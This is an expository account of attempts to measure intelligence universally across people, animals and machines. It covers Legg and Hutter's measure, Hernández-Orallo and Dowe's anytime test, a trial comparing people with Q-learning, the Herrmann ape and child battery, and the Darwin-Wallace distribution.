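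Finally, the formula ignores computing time, which Legg and Hutter left out on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that without a time limit, building an intelligent system looks easier than it is, since an exhaustive search through all possible answers might count as intelligent.

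Some critics raised a more basic objection, that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, an agent that has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 might have to predict whether the fourth is 0 or 1. If all four-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, 0000 is as likely as 0001, so every rule for predicting the last digit is right half the time.

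Legg and Hutter reply that their measure doesn't treat all problems as equally likely. If 0000 has a complexity of 2 and 0001 a complexity of 4, their weights are 0.25 and 0.0625, and an agent that predicts 0 after 000 will be right 80 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes equal weights, so it doesn't apply to their measure. They allow that some broader theorem might limit what computable agents can score, but they knew of none. However, a high score then means success in a world where environments that are simple by the standards of one reference machine are common. The reply leaves open whether animals, people or useful machines live in such a world.

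### The anytime test

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn the definition into a practical test. They wanted it to work for any subject, at any level and any speed. A tester could stop it at any moment and still get a score, and the estimate would improve the longer the test ran. In a press release, *On the hunt for universal intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo said that until then there had been no way to check whether AI systems were more intelligent than those of 20 years earlier.

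They replaced K with a measure that a computer can calculate, adapting Levin's idea of adding a charge for running time:

Ktmax(μ, n) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂(longest response time in the first n steps)

As before, l(p) is the length of a program p, which here produces the environment, and time means computation steps. An environment that is slow to respond therefore counts as complex and is rarely sampled. The limit of n steps is needed because some environments, such as one that checks ever larger numbers for primality, keep getting slower. The test uses a finite sample of environments and a finite number of steps in each.

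To exclude useless environments, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require every environment to be reward-sensitive, meaning that at any point the agent has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. Mistakes can still be permanent, as they often are in life, but the agent's later actions can always affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. It would pass if the score also depended on how long the player lasted before losing.

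Environments must also be balanced, which means that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random can expect an average of 0. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and each cell has a button. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell gives a reward of 1, and pressing the one for the black ball's cell gives −1. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, one that always presses the second or always the third averages −0.25, and one that presses at random averages 0. If all rewards were positive, a fast but unintelligent agent could accumulate points just by acting often. The anytime test averages the rewards instead of adding them up.

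Averaging rewards could let an agent score well by acting once, getting lucky and stopping. To prevent this, the test multiplies the number of actions by the fraction of the allotted time that had passed when the agent last acted, rounds down, and counts only that many of the agent's rewards. If an agent acts once early on and then stops, none of its rewards count.

The test adapts to the subject as it goes along. It starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a time slot of one microsecond, and after each environment it applies two rules:

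new complexity = old complexity × (1 + average reward / 2)

new time slot = old time slot × 1.5

An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 moves up to 10, and one that averages −0.5 moves down to 6. No environment comes up twice, so memorising answers doesn't help. Failing on purpose to get back to easy environments doesn't help much either, since a big drop in complexity requires a big negative reward. The score at any moment is the average reward over all the environments so far.

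These rules keep simple environments from dominating the test, because a capable agent soon moves on to more complex ones. They only partly solve the problem of choosing a reference machine. The choice matters less in a longer test with more environments, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that it can still introduce bias.

The scoring also assumes that an agent can do something useful at any level of complexity. If an agent could do nothing useful above a certain level, the test would keep it near that level, its gains and losses would roughly cancel out, and its average would drift towards zero, whether the level was low or high. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect no such limit, because complex environments contain many simple patterns that even a modest agent can exploit. They leave confirming this for Ktmax to later work.

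The first time slots last only microseconds, which puts slow subjects at a disadvantage. With these settings, the slot doesn't reach a full second until the 36th environment, after about three seconds of testing, and a 21-minute test covers about 50 environments. A person who needs a second for each action would score about zero on the first 35 and could average at most 0.3 even with perfect play from then on. A tester who knows roughly how fast the subject is can start with a longer slot. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a second version that counts steps instead of seconds. A subject that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is probably slow but intelligent. A tester can therefore infer speed, a processing trait, from the subject's actions and their timing, without examining the system's internals.

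### People against Q-learning

Hernández-Orallo led a project based on these ideas, called ANYNT (Anytime Universal Intelligence), which the Spanish science ministry funded under a programme for high-risk research. Insa Cabrera wrote the first software as a degree project and described it in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes* (2010). A year later, he used it in his master's thesis to compare people with a program. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues presented the comparison at a conference in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011).

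Each environment in the trial was a set of cells linked by possible moves. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in a repeating pattern. The subject gained by landing in the same cell as Good and lost by landing in the same cell as Evil. Rewards lasted only one step, so the subject had to anticipate Good's next move instead of just following it.

The program was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation and updates the table after every reward. Insa Cabrera first ran it alone in 300 randomly generated environments, for 10,000 steps each. The test gave sensible results for this single kind of subject. Q-learning improved slowly, eventually overtook a simple program that moved to Good's cell whenever it could, and did worse in more complex environments.

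Insa Cabrera then recruited 20 doctoral students, researchers and professors, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Each person took one test made up of seven environments, which grew from three cells to nine and allowed between 20 and 80 steps each, for a total of 350 steps per test. A Q-learning agent took the same 20 tests. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen. The instructions were to collect as many positive rewards as possible, and didn't mention Good or Evil.

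Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Scores fell as the patterns became more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, so the complexity measure tracked difficulty for both.

Twenty people are too few to show that people and machines are equally good at the task, but the researchers had expected people to do much better and found no sign that they did. Insa Cabrera concludes that people and machines can take the same test, but that this one failed to place them correctly on one scale. The result reminded him of the Perl program that passed IQ tests. A test can give sensible results for people and for machines separately and still be useless for comparing them.

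Some features of the trial favoured the program. Insa Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best. Most of the people said afterwards that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and many found the colours distracting. Part of a low score therefore reflected the time people spent working out the task, a drawback of reward-based testing that Legg and Hutter had acknowledged.

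The trial also left out much of the 2010 design. The environments got larger in a fixed order whatever the subject did, so the trial never tested the adaptive part of the anytime test. Good and Evil repeated their moves without reacting to anyone, and the complexity estimates came from an ordinary file-compression program. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this prototype than against the anytime test Hernández-Orallo and Dowe described.

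Insa Cabrera suspected a deeper fault in the choice of environments. A generator that favours short programs almost never produces an environment in which knowledge from one task helps with the next, or in which other agents are worth cooperating with. People are good at both reusing knowledge and cooperating. This reopens the question left by the reply to the no-free-lunch objection, because weighting problems by simplicity may favour a world quite unlike the one in which human intelligence developed.

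This diagnosis is somewhat circular, because Insa Cabrera assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning and judges the test by whether it ranks people higher. Few would dispute the assumption, and it is a reasonable way to check the test's validity. But a universal test is meant to rank unfamiliar systems about which nobody has reliable intuitions. If its designers change the environments whenever the ranking looks wrong, they are doing something close to what Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticised in IQ batteries that experts keep adjusting. Legg and Hutter could have accepted the result more easily, because they had already wondered whether people would score well.

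Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had an independent reason for wanting different environments. Animals and people evolved among other living things, which account for much of the complexity around them, whereas a random generator would practically never produce an intelligent agent. They suggested measuring agents alone first and then adding agents of similar ability to the environments. When Insa Cabrera put the other programs in the same environment as Q-learning, its scores fell, because every extra agent multiplied the number of situations in its table. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo later studied how several reinforcement-learning algorithms perform when they have to cooperate or compete with agents of differing intelligence.

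## One scale for people, animals and machines: universal psychometrics (2012 to 2016)

People and a simple program, Q-learning, had scored similarly in the earlier trial, but its designers kept the single scale and widened the project. In *Universal psychometrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014) set out to measure cognitive abilities across what they call the machine kingdom, the set of all interactive systems whose behaviour a computer could in principle reproduce, including animals and people. María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda, who works on research methods for the behavioural sciences at the Complutense University of Madrid, had already helped to compare children with apes on the same set of tests.

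In *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* (2011), an article for The Conversation, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that the machine kingdom is harder to survey than the animal kingdom, because only computability and resources limit what a machine can do. They add that a test that works for every machine must also work for every animal. Their argument relies on the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and on the assumption that a computer could reproduce whatever animals and people do.

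Machines need testing even when their code is available, because someone who knows every line of a program may still be unable to work out what it will do. Hernández-Orallo calls evaluation by inspecting the program "white-box" and evaluation by behaviour "black-box". He reports that white-box evaluation was becoming rarer as AI systems grew more complex and less predictable.

### From tasks to abilities

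Most AI researchers tested whether a system could do one particular job. Hernández-Orallo connects this habit with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. By that standard, a chess program succeeds if it wins, however it does so. Its builders supply much of the knowledge, so a test of the program is partly a test of them. Hernández-Orallo suggests that it was really Deep Blue's research team, with the help of a powerful computer, that beat Garry Kasparov.

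Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. A robot could check whether it was looking at a chessboard or a bridge table and start the matching program. It would pass both tests but be unable to play draughts. Hernández-Orallo calls this the big-switch approach, and the Perl program that passed IQ tests worked the same way.

He proposes testing abilities as well. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task but not sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. The aim of AI would then be to make machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. One competition already did this in part by giving programs the rules of a game only when play began. But the organisers picked the games by hand, and Hernández-Orallo expected many of the programs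 that played well to be helpless at video games.

Tests of tasks and tests of abilities can use the same formula for a score:

score = sum over all tasks μ in M of: p(μ) × expected result on μ

M is the set of tasks and p gives each task's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For a chess test, M might contain games against various opponents. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same form, with every computable environment in M and weights that halve with each extra bit of complexity. To define an ability this way, someone has to choose M and p. The tester must also find a way to present the tasks to every kind of subject.

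### Separating the task from the interface

Stephen Hawking could not speak and communicated slowly through speech equipment and assistants who followed his facial cues, so many conventional intelligence tests would have greatly underestimated him. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use his case to distinguish a task from its interface, the means by which the subject receives information and responds. They define a universal test as one task with an unlimited number of possible interfaces. The task has to stay the same for everyone, while the tester fits the interface to the subject.

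They also describe two people who were thought to be in a vegetative state. Kate Allatt could spell words by blinking. Scott Routley answered yes-or-no questions through mental imagery while a scanner recorded his brain activity. Blinking is overt behaviour, but Routley's answers are harder to classify, because nobody could have observed them without the scanner.

A fair interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. A one-to-one correspondence between what different subjects see would let anyone translate from one to the other and back without loss, but the translation might take a lot of work. If a tester shuffled the pixels in a picture of a maze in a fixed order, the picture would keep all its information, but a person would no longer see a maze. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore also want to limit the computing that a translation requires. The Q-learning trial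 met this condition fairly well, since the program's data was easy to convert into what people saw on the screen. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype may well have been universal, even though it didn't measure intelligence properly.

To suit a subject's speed, a test must adjust both working time, which is how long the subject has to respond, and exposition time, which is how long the information stays in view. A chimpanzee called Ayumu could note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one of them in that time. A test with such short exposures would make people seem incapable of tasks they could easily do with more viewing time. The anytime test adjusted only working time. The resolution of the information also matters. For example, dolphins use whistles and clicks within the same band of sound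 for different purposes, and a listener attending to the wrong scale would miss the pattern.

The proposed remedy is to try many configurations, meaning combinations of timing and resolution, and keep the subject's best result:

U(π, M) = the largest value, over all configurations θ, of Υ(π, M, θ)

Here π is the subject, M is the set of tasks, and Υ is the score that the subject would reach in configuration θ with unlimited testing time. If a person scored 0.2 when each picture appeared for 60 milliseconds and 0.7 when it stayed for two seconds, the result would be 0.7. In practice, a universal test has to be adaptive. It chooses a task, a configuration and a time slot, records the result, and uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. After a poor result, it can try an easier task or a different configuration.

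Because the result is the maximum over the configurations tried, it normally underestimates the subject's ability. There is always another configuration to try, so a low score never proves that the subject lacks the ability. Researchers on animal cognition have sometimes taken decades to find the right set-up for a species.

Two errors go in the opposite direction. The first is luck. A subject that guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, but over 100 configurations it has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one perfect result. The formula avoids this by assuming unlimited time in each configuration. A real tester has limited time and would have to repeat the best result before accepting it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo themselves point out the second error, which is that the tester may train the subject during a long search for the best configuration.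 Some artificial systems can avoid this by starting afresh for each attempt, but an animal can't.

### Rewards, motivation and prior knowledge

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, a universal test uses rewards instead of instructions, so the tester has to know what the subject wants. Researchers in zoos and aquariums often ask the keepers which rewards suit a particular animal. When a subject's goals are unknown, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest choosing rewards by observing its habits and which changes it resists. A failed test is hard to interpret, because the subject may lack the ability or the tester may have misjudged its goals.

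Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish five levels of universality according to how much the tester knows. At the first level, the tester knows a suitable configuration, the medium of communication, the reward system and which thing in the environment is the subject. Each further level removes one of these. At the fifth, the tester must first find out whether there is anyone to test, as in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Reliability falls with each level. They admit that a fully universal test of everything in the physical world, in a reasonable time, is "just a theoretical idea". They are more hopeful about tests in simple virtual worlds, and about cases where the tester has some of this knowledge.

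Prior knowledge complicates testing even when the subject is familiar. Researchers in the Florida Keys repeatedly showed a dolphin called Talon two panels with different numbers of dots, and rewarded it for choosing the panel with fewer. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, points out that many animals will choose the larger amount of peanuts or fish without any training, because evolution has prepared them for that task. A programmer can also write a program that counts the dots without error. All three subjects could choose correctly, but only Talon would have learned the rule during the experiment.

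Hernández-Orallo recommends measuring an ability, rather than a ready-made skill, by running many trials with randomly varied items. Repetition gives the subject a chance to learn, and variation prevents it from memorising answers. For example, the dots should vary in size as well as number, so that their total area isn't a reliable clue. This method works better for animals than for programs whose designers have read the test, because those designers can build in the rule that it rewards.

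### Apes and children on one battery

Herrmann, Call, Hernández-Lloreda and colleagues (2007) show in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* how difficult such a comparison is even among close relatives. They tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, in close contact with people. None of the subjects had taken the tests before.

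Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know whether people are more intelligent than other apes in general, or have special skills for learning from one another. The first hypothesis predicts that children will do better than other apes at everything, and the second that children who haven't started school will be ahead mainly in social tasks.

In most tasks an experimenter sat behind a table, facing the subject through a transparent panel or a mesh. The panel had three holes, and the subject could choose a hiding place by putting a finger through one. Each subject did all 16 tasks in three to five hours spread over several days. The scores below are the proportions of correct responses.

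| Task | What the subject has to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where a reward is | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward moved out of sight | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Rotation | Follow a reward through a rotation | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Transposition | Follow a reward as it changes places | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Relative numbers | Tell which quantity is larger | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
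| Addition | Do the same after quantities are added | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Noise | Find a reward from the noise it makes | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Shape | Find a reward from how it alters a cover's look | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Tool use | Get a reward with a stick | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Tool properties | Tell a working tool from a useless one | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
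| Comprehension | Use a hint about where a reward is | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pointing | Gesture to get a hidden reward | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture where the other person can see | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gaze following | Look where someone else is looking | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Intentions | Tell what someone tried and failed to do | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On the first ten tasks, which concern the physical world, children and chimpanzees both averaged 0.68 and orangutans 0.59. On the six social tasks, children averaged 0.74, chimpanzees 0.36 and orangutans 0.33. Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that humans have special social skills, and as no support for the view that they have a general advantage. They allow for another explanation, because the children also did better on the three causal tasks that didn't involve using a tool. People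 may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes, including what someone else is thinking.

Children and chimpanzees had the same average of 0.68 but very different profiles. Children were far behind chimpanzees at using a stick and well ahead at finding a reward by its noise. The social averages correspond to equal weights for three groups of tasks, one of which consists only of social learning, with just three trials. If all six social tasks had equal weights, the averages would be 0.72 for children and 0.44 for chimpanzees, and the gap would fall from 38 points to 28. The children would still be clearly ahead, but the size of their lead depends partly on the choice of p.

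Motivation could have distorted the comparison, so Herrmann and colleagues also tested temperament by recording how readily the subjects approached new objects, people and rewards. The children were shyer or less interested than the apes, so discomfort probably doesn't explain the apes' low social scores. Temperament wasn't related to social scores in any species, though bolder apes did better on the physical tasks. In all three species, individuals who were better at holding back an impulse also did better on the physical tasks. Temperament and impulse control are behavioural features in Hernández-Orallo's wide sense, and a tester who recorded only correct answers would have missed how they relate to performance.

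Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is an issue that people designed and ran the battery. They reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with people or with members of their own species. They also warn against reading much into absolute scores, because guessing could succeed in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

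To take this battery, a computer program would need a robot body or a simulation, and a numerical reward instead of food. The result would then depend largely on the interface. If the program received the positions of the cups as coordinates, it could remember where a reward is by storing one number, but if it had to work from a camera, the same item would also test vision. Hernández-Orallo wrote in 2016 that many animal tasks, such as those on memory, would be too easy for machines, while others would be too hard because they require navigating or recognising things in the real world. The temperament test would be meaningless unless the program had some equivalent of fear or curiosity. A designer who had read the published descriptions could also add a rule such as "choose the cup that the person looks at", whereas the children and apes came to the tasks without preparation. A program that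 averaged 0.68 would therefore not necessarily be as able as a chimpanzee.

### One score, different abilities

The same score can also reflect different abilities in living subjects. *The Structure of Individual Differences* (2010) examines which scores rose and fell together within each species across 15 tasks that the 106 chimpanzees and 105 children had taken. Both species had a similar factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, while the children had separate factors for physical and social tasks. A social score may therefore reflect a distinct social ability in a child and something broader in a chimpanzee.

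*Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026) complicates this further. Researchers gave six tasks to 48 apes of four species, in ten sessions over a year and a half. The differences between individuals were stable, so the tasks did measure something. Scores on the nonsocial tasks correlated with each other, but scores on the social tasks correlated neither with each other nor with the nonsocial ones. In Discover Wildlife's *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes*, Manuel Bohn explains that the team didn't find the clusters they had expected "from a human perspective", and adds that researchers have no tools built specifically for assessing the different aspects of great ape cognition.

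Forty-eight apes are a small sample for studying correlations, and the tasks differed from those used in 2007. But if apes' scores on social tasks don't correlate, an average over six such tasks may not measure any single ability. The results for individual tasks are more reliable. Chimpanzees copied the demonstrated solution much less often than children did, though it is unclear what that shows about social intelligence in general.

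### Choosing the population

Chimpanzees and children belong to species with many members, whereas a tester can create a population of machines. Suppose there are four programs and two tests, one of letter series and one of mazes. Program A passes both tests, B fails both, C passes only the series and D passes only the mazes. In a population of copies of A and B, the two tests are perfectly correlated, and a factor analyst would find a strong general factor, *g*. In a population of copies of C and D, the correlation is −1. With equal numbers of all four, it is zero. The programs are the same in each case, so *g* depends entirely on which ones the tester includes.

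Norms have the same weakness. Anyone can fill the reference group with weak programs, or strong ones, by copying files. A tester could include only the AI systems that people use, weighted by popularity. That might help buyers compare products, but the scale would change with every new release and would reflect the market as much as the systems.

Hernández-Orallo's alternative is to define difficulty by the effort of finding a solution. A solution here is a policy, meaning a procedure for acting in the task, and it is acceptable if its results are good enough. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy and check that it works. This extends the idea behind the C-test to tasks in which the subject acts and chance plays a part. The result is roughly Levin's Kt with an added term for checking:

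difficulty = L + log₂ S + log₂ n

where L is the policy's length in bits, S is the number of steps it takes in one trial, and n is the number of trials needed to check it. Checking takes repeated trials because a bad policy may succeed by luck.

Talon's task is an example, with invented numbers. Counting the dots takes a policy of 20 bits and 64 steps per trial. With 16 trials to check it, its total is 20 + 6 + 4, or 30. A cruder policy, choosing the panel with less black on it, takes 12 bits and 16 steps and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its total is 12 + 4 + 4, or 20. The difficulty of the task is therefore 20 if the tester accepts 80 per cent accuracy, and 30 if the tester requires 95 per cent. Hernández-Orallo accepts this consequence and holds that difficulty makes no sense without a threshold.

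Difficulty in this sense is a property of a whole task, and a single item is easy or hard only relative to a set of items large enough to rule out memorising. For example, *gabcdef* seems easier to sort than *gdaefcb* because only one letter is out of place. If either string were the only item, though, the shortest policy would be to print *abcdefg* without reading the string, and the two items would be equally difficult.

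Like the C-test's k, this measure doesn't depend on who takes the test. It depends, though, on the threshold, on the programming language used to measure L, and on the hints in the task, since rewards along the way shorten the search. It also doesn't distinguish search by an individual from search by a culture or by evolution. Following someone's gaze may take a lot of search to discover, but evolution had presumably done much of that search before the children in the battery were born. So, as with the C-test, success doesn't show how much of the search the subject did. To find that out from behaviour, a tester has to record how performance improves over repeated trials.

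### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

A measure of difficulty doesn't determine which tasks belong in a test of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues had already addressed that question in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011). Environments sampled with simplicity weights almost never contain other agents, so the researchers compared using such environments to evaluating intelligent agents for Mars. They cited results from Herrmann and colleagues and wanted to give more weight to environments that contain other agents with social abilities.

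Population sizes in nature can't be used directly as weights, because cockroaches greatly outnumber people even though an individual cockroach is not very adaptable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore designed an artificial selection process in which every agent has the same body and only behaviour matters. They named the result after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace.

The process starts with an environment that has room for *m* agents. A random draw selects the environment and each agent, with shorter programs more likely, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. The agents then act and collect rewards between −1 and 1. At every step, each agent may die, with a probability that depends on its average reward R so far:

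chance of dying = δ × (1 − R) / 2 + ε

Here δ and ε are small numbers that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always gets the highest reward has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step, one that averages zero has a 6 per cent chance, and one that always gets the lowest has an 11 per cent chance. New agents replace the dead ones. From time to time a new environment also replaces the old one, so that agents can't survive just by specialising in it. After *i* steps, each possible agent π has some probability q_i(π) of being present, and the Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree *i* is

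p_i(μ, π₁, …, π_m) = 2^(−K(μ)) × q_i(π₁) × … × q_i(π_m)

where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Agents that do well in company should become more common as *i* grows, much as mammals are more common on Earth now than in the Precambrian. A subject's intelligence would then be its average success in environments drawn from this distribution.

How well this works depends on where the replacements come from, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow two options. The first is to draw them from the original distribution. With the numbers above, the most successful agents live for 100 steps on average and the least successful for about nine, so selection can never make an agent more than 11 times as common as it was in the original draw. If a capable agent needs a program 50 bits longer than a trivial one, the trivial agent is about a quadrillion times as likely to be drawn, and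 a factor of 11 hardly matters. The second option is to draw replacements from the distribution as it has evolved so far. Successful agents then multiply, somewhat as if they were reproducing. If a capable agent always gets the highest reward and nearly all the others average zero, its share relative to theirs grows by about 5 per cent per step, which offsets the 50-bit difference in roughly 700 steps. The choice between the two options can therefore determine whether the distribution contains other intelligent agents at all.

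The designer also has to choose *i*, *m*, δ, ε, how often environments change, and reference machines for both environments and agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that this gives infinitely many definitions of intelligence. They also note that for any given Darwin-Wallace distribution, there is probably a reference machine whose ordinary simplicity weights would roughly match it. If so, the arbitrariness has moved from the choice of a reference machine to the settings of an evolutionary process. This is still some improvement, because people can debate how many agents an environment should hold or how often it should change, but they have little reason to prefer one programming language over another.

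Including other agents in the task also has a drawback, since scores depend on a population again. Nobody uses other subjects' scores to set the scale, but a subject that does well against one set of opponents may do badly against another. Hernández-Orallo makes this point about competitions in general, where results are always relative to the opponents.

Nobody can compute the distribution exactly, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose an approximation. Testers would place a first generation of agents in simple environments, keep those with the best average rewards, and use these "certified" agents to populate the next level of the test. A very intelligent agent might do worse at a low level than a less intelligent one, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest giving it another chance at a higher level. The test favours competition if agents use up the rewards they collect, but it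 can favour cooperation if the rewards remain for others. Unlike the theoretical distribution, this procedure can begin only with agents that someone has built, so the first generation would depend on which programs researchers submitted.

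## The Measure of All Minds and its wide notion of behaviour (2017)

Nearly all the tests so far measure how well a subject performs. In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo drew together almost two decades of work and set the broader aim of measuring behavioural features in general.

In the last chapter, *Exploitation and Exploration* (2017), Hernández-Orallo writes that good psychometric tests, properly given, produce accurate and valid results for individual humans. He saw a need for new tests because there were now subjects that had not existed a few years earlier. Many of these are machines, but some are people whose abilities depend on devices. Someone who navigates by phone may do well with it and badly without it, so a tester has to decide whether to test the person alone or with the phone.

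### What counts as a behavioural feature

In the opening chapter, *Extended Nature* (2017), Hernández-Orallo asks how the systems in the machine kingdom usually react and what they are able to do. Behavioural features include both personality traits, which mainly concern how a system reacts, and cognitive abilities, which mainly concern what it can do. The publisher's description of the book also mentions perceptual, developmental, social, verbal and collective features. A collective feature belongs to a group, such as a team or a swarm of robots.

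In a later chapter, *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), Hernández-Orallo explains that he deliberately left emotional states off the list because a behavioural feature describes how a subject behaves in general, not in one particular state. A dog that cowers during a thunderstorm is in a state of fear. If it also avoids strangers, new food and unfamiliar rooms month after month, it is timid, and timidity is a behavioural feature.

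The boundary between a passing state and a stable trait is harder to draw for some machines. A language model instructed to be cautious may act cautiously for as long as the instruction is there. That caution could count as a state of the model or as a trait of the model and instruction together. The rule about general behaviour doesn't determine which, so the tester has to specify which system they are measuring.

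Hernández-Orallo treats features of processing largely as abilities. In 2016 he described the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-known model of human abilities with general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include short-term memory, processing speed and reaction time, as well as quantitative reasoning and reading and writing. A tester can measure all of these from outside. For short-term memory, for instance, the tester can find the longest list of digits that someone can repeat. Measuring the cognitive processing that Coelho Mollo noticed in the book therefore need not involve looking inside the subject.

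Hernández-Orallo extends the idea to living things very different from humans, including plants, swarms and bacteria. In *The Evaluation of Non-human Natural Behaviour* (2017) he quotes Charles Darwin's view that the mental powers of people and the higher animals differ greatly in degree but not in kind, and adds that not everyone accepts it even now. If Darwin is right, a single scale can hold both an ape and a person, but if the difference is one of kind, a test may score both without measuring the same feature in each.

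### The psychometric profile

A psychometric profile gives a subject's values on many behavioural features instead of a single total. Hernández-Orallo wants these features to be abilities, each covering a range of related tasks. In *The Arrangement of Abilities* (2017), he calls a profile built from individual tasks, such as chess or driving, mostly useless for working out how a system will behave in a new situation. There are infinitely many tasks, and a result on one explains and predicts nothing about the others unless something connects them.

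Correlations could show which tasks belong together, but when the subjects are machines, the correlations depend on which machines the tester includes, as in the earlier example of four programs. Hernández-Orallo instead compares tasks by their acceptable policies, using a measure of similarity from algorithmic information theory.

Comparing tasks by their policies gives different results from comparing them by their descriptions. "Decide whether this number is even" and "decide whether this number is prime" are almost the same instruction, but the first requires checking only the last digit, while the second requires a search for divisors. Sorting words from A to Z and sorting them from Z to A, however, take nearly the same procedure. If a sorting program were 40 bits long and 3 more bits were enough to reverse its order, the two tasks would be very close, regardless of who had taken the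 test.

Closeness between policies shows how much of one solution could be reused for another task, but not whether a particular subject will reuse it. A program with a separate routine for every task might sort from A to Z but fail completely at sorting from Z to A, so the tester still has to check whether an ability inferred from some tasks extends to the rest.

Within this scheme, Hernández-Orallo describes intelligence in two ways that are not obviously the same. In the 2016 paper, he notes that merging two classes of tasks gives a more general class, and so a more general ability. Repeating this eventually gives a class of all cognitive tasks, and general intelligence is the corresponding ability. In a blog post about the book, *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), he describes intelligence as "not a monolithic concept but a conglomerate of behavioural features". The two descriptions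 are compatible if a general intelligence score summarises the profile and is not another component of it.

Any such summary loses information. Suppose one subject scores 0.6 on each of memory, reasoning and spatial tasks, and another scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With equal weights, both average 0.6. The 2016 paper also mentions taking the worst or the best result. The first subject ranks higher on worst results (0.6 against 0.1), but the second ranks higher on best results (0.9 against 0.6). A buyer who needs a machine that never fails badly would look at the worst result, and one who needs a specialist would look at the best.

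Averages would lose less information if abilities tended to rise together. In people, according to Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the general factor *g* explains less of the differences among abler individuals. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), reports that Hernández-Orallo conjectures the opposite for minds in general: *g* becomes stronger as intelligence increases. If so, a single number would describe very intelligent machines better than it describes simple ones. Testing the conjecture would require a defensible sample of machines, which his approach was designed to avoid needing.

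Hernández-Orallo later worked on which abilities a profile should include. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, he proposes 14 abilities for characterising AI systems. He treats them as clusters and allows that a system may have one without another.

### Why personality belongs in the measurement

In the *Preface*, Hernández-Orallo includes the measurement of artificial personalities among the open questions of his field. Personality matters even to a tester interested only in ability, because two equally able subjects can get different scores when one is more persistent, bolder or more curious. A tester who ignores this will mistake a difference in personality for one in ability.

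Two people who are equally good at solving puzzles might face 20 of them, each of which either person would solve half the time if they worked on it. One works on all 20 and can expect to solve 10. The other gets discouraged after 12, leaves the rest blank and can expect to solve 6. If the tester marks blanks as failures and applies the item response model from earlier, with a slope of 1, the second person's estimated ability comes out about 0.85 lower, entirely because they were less persistent.

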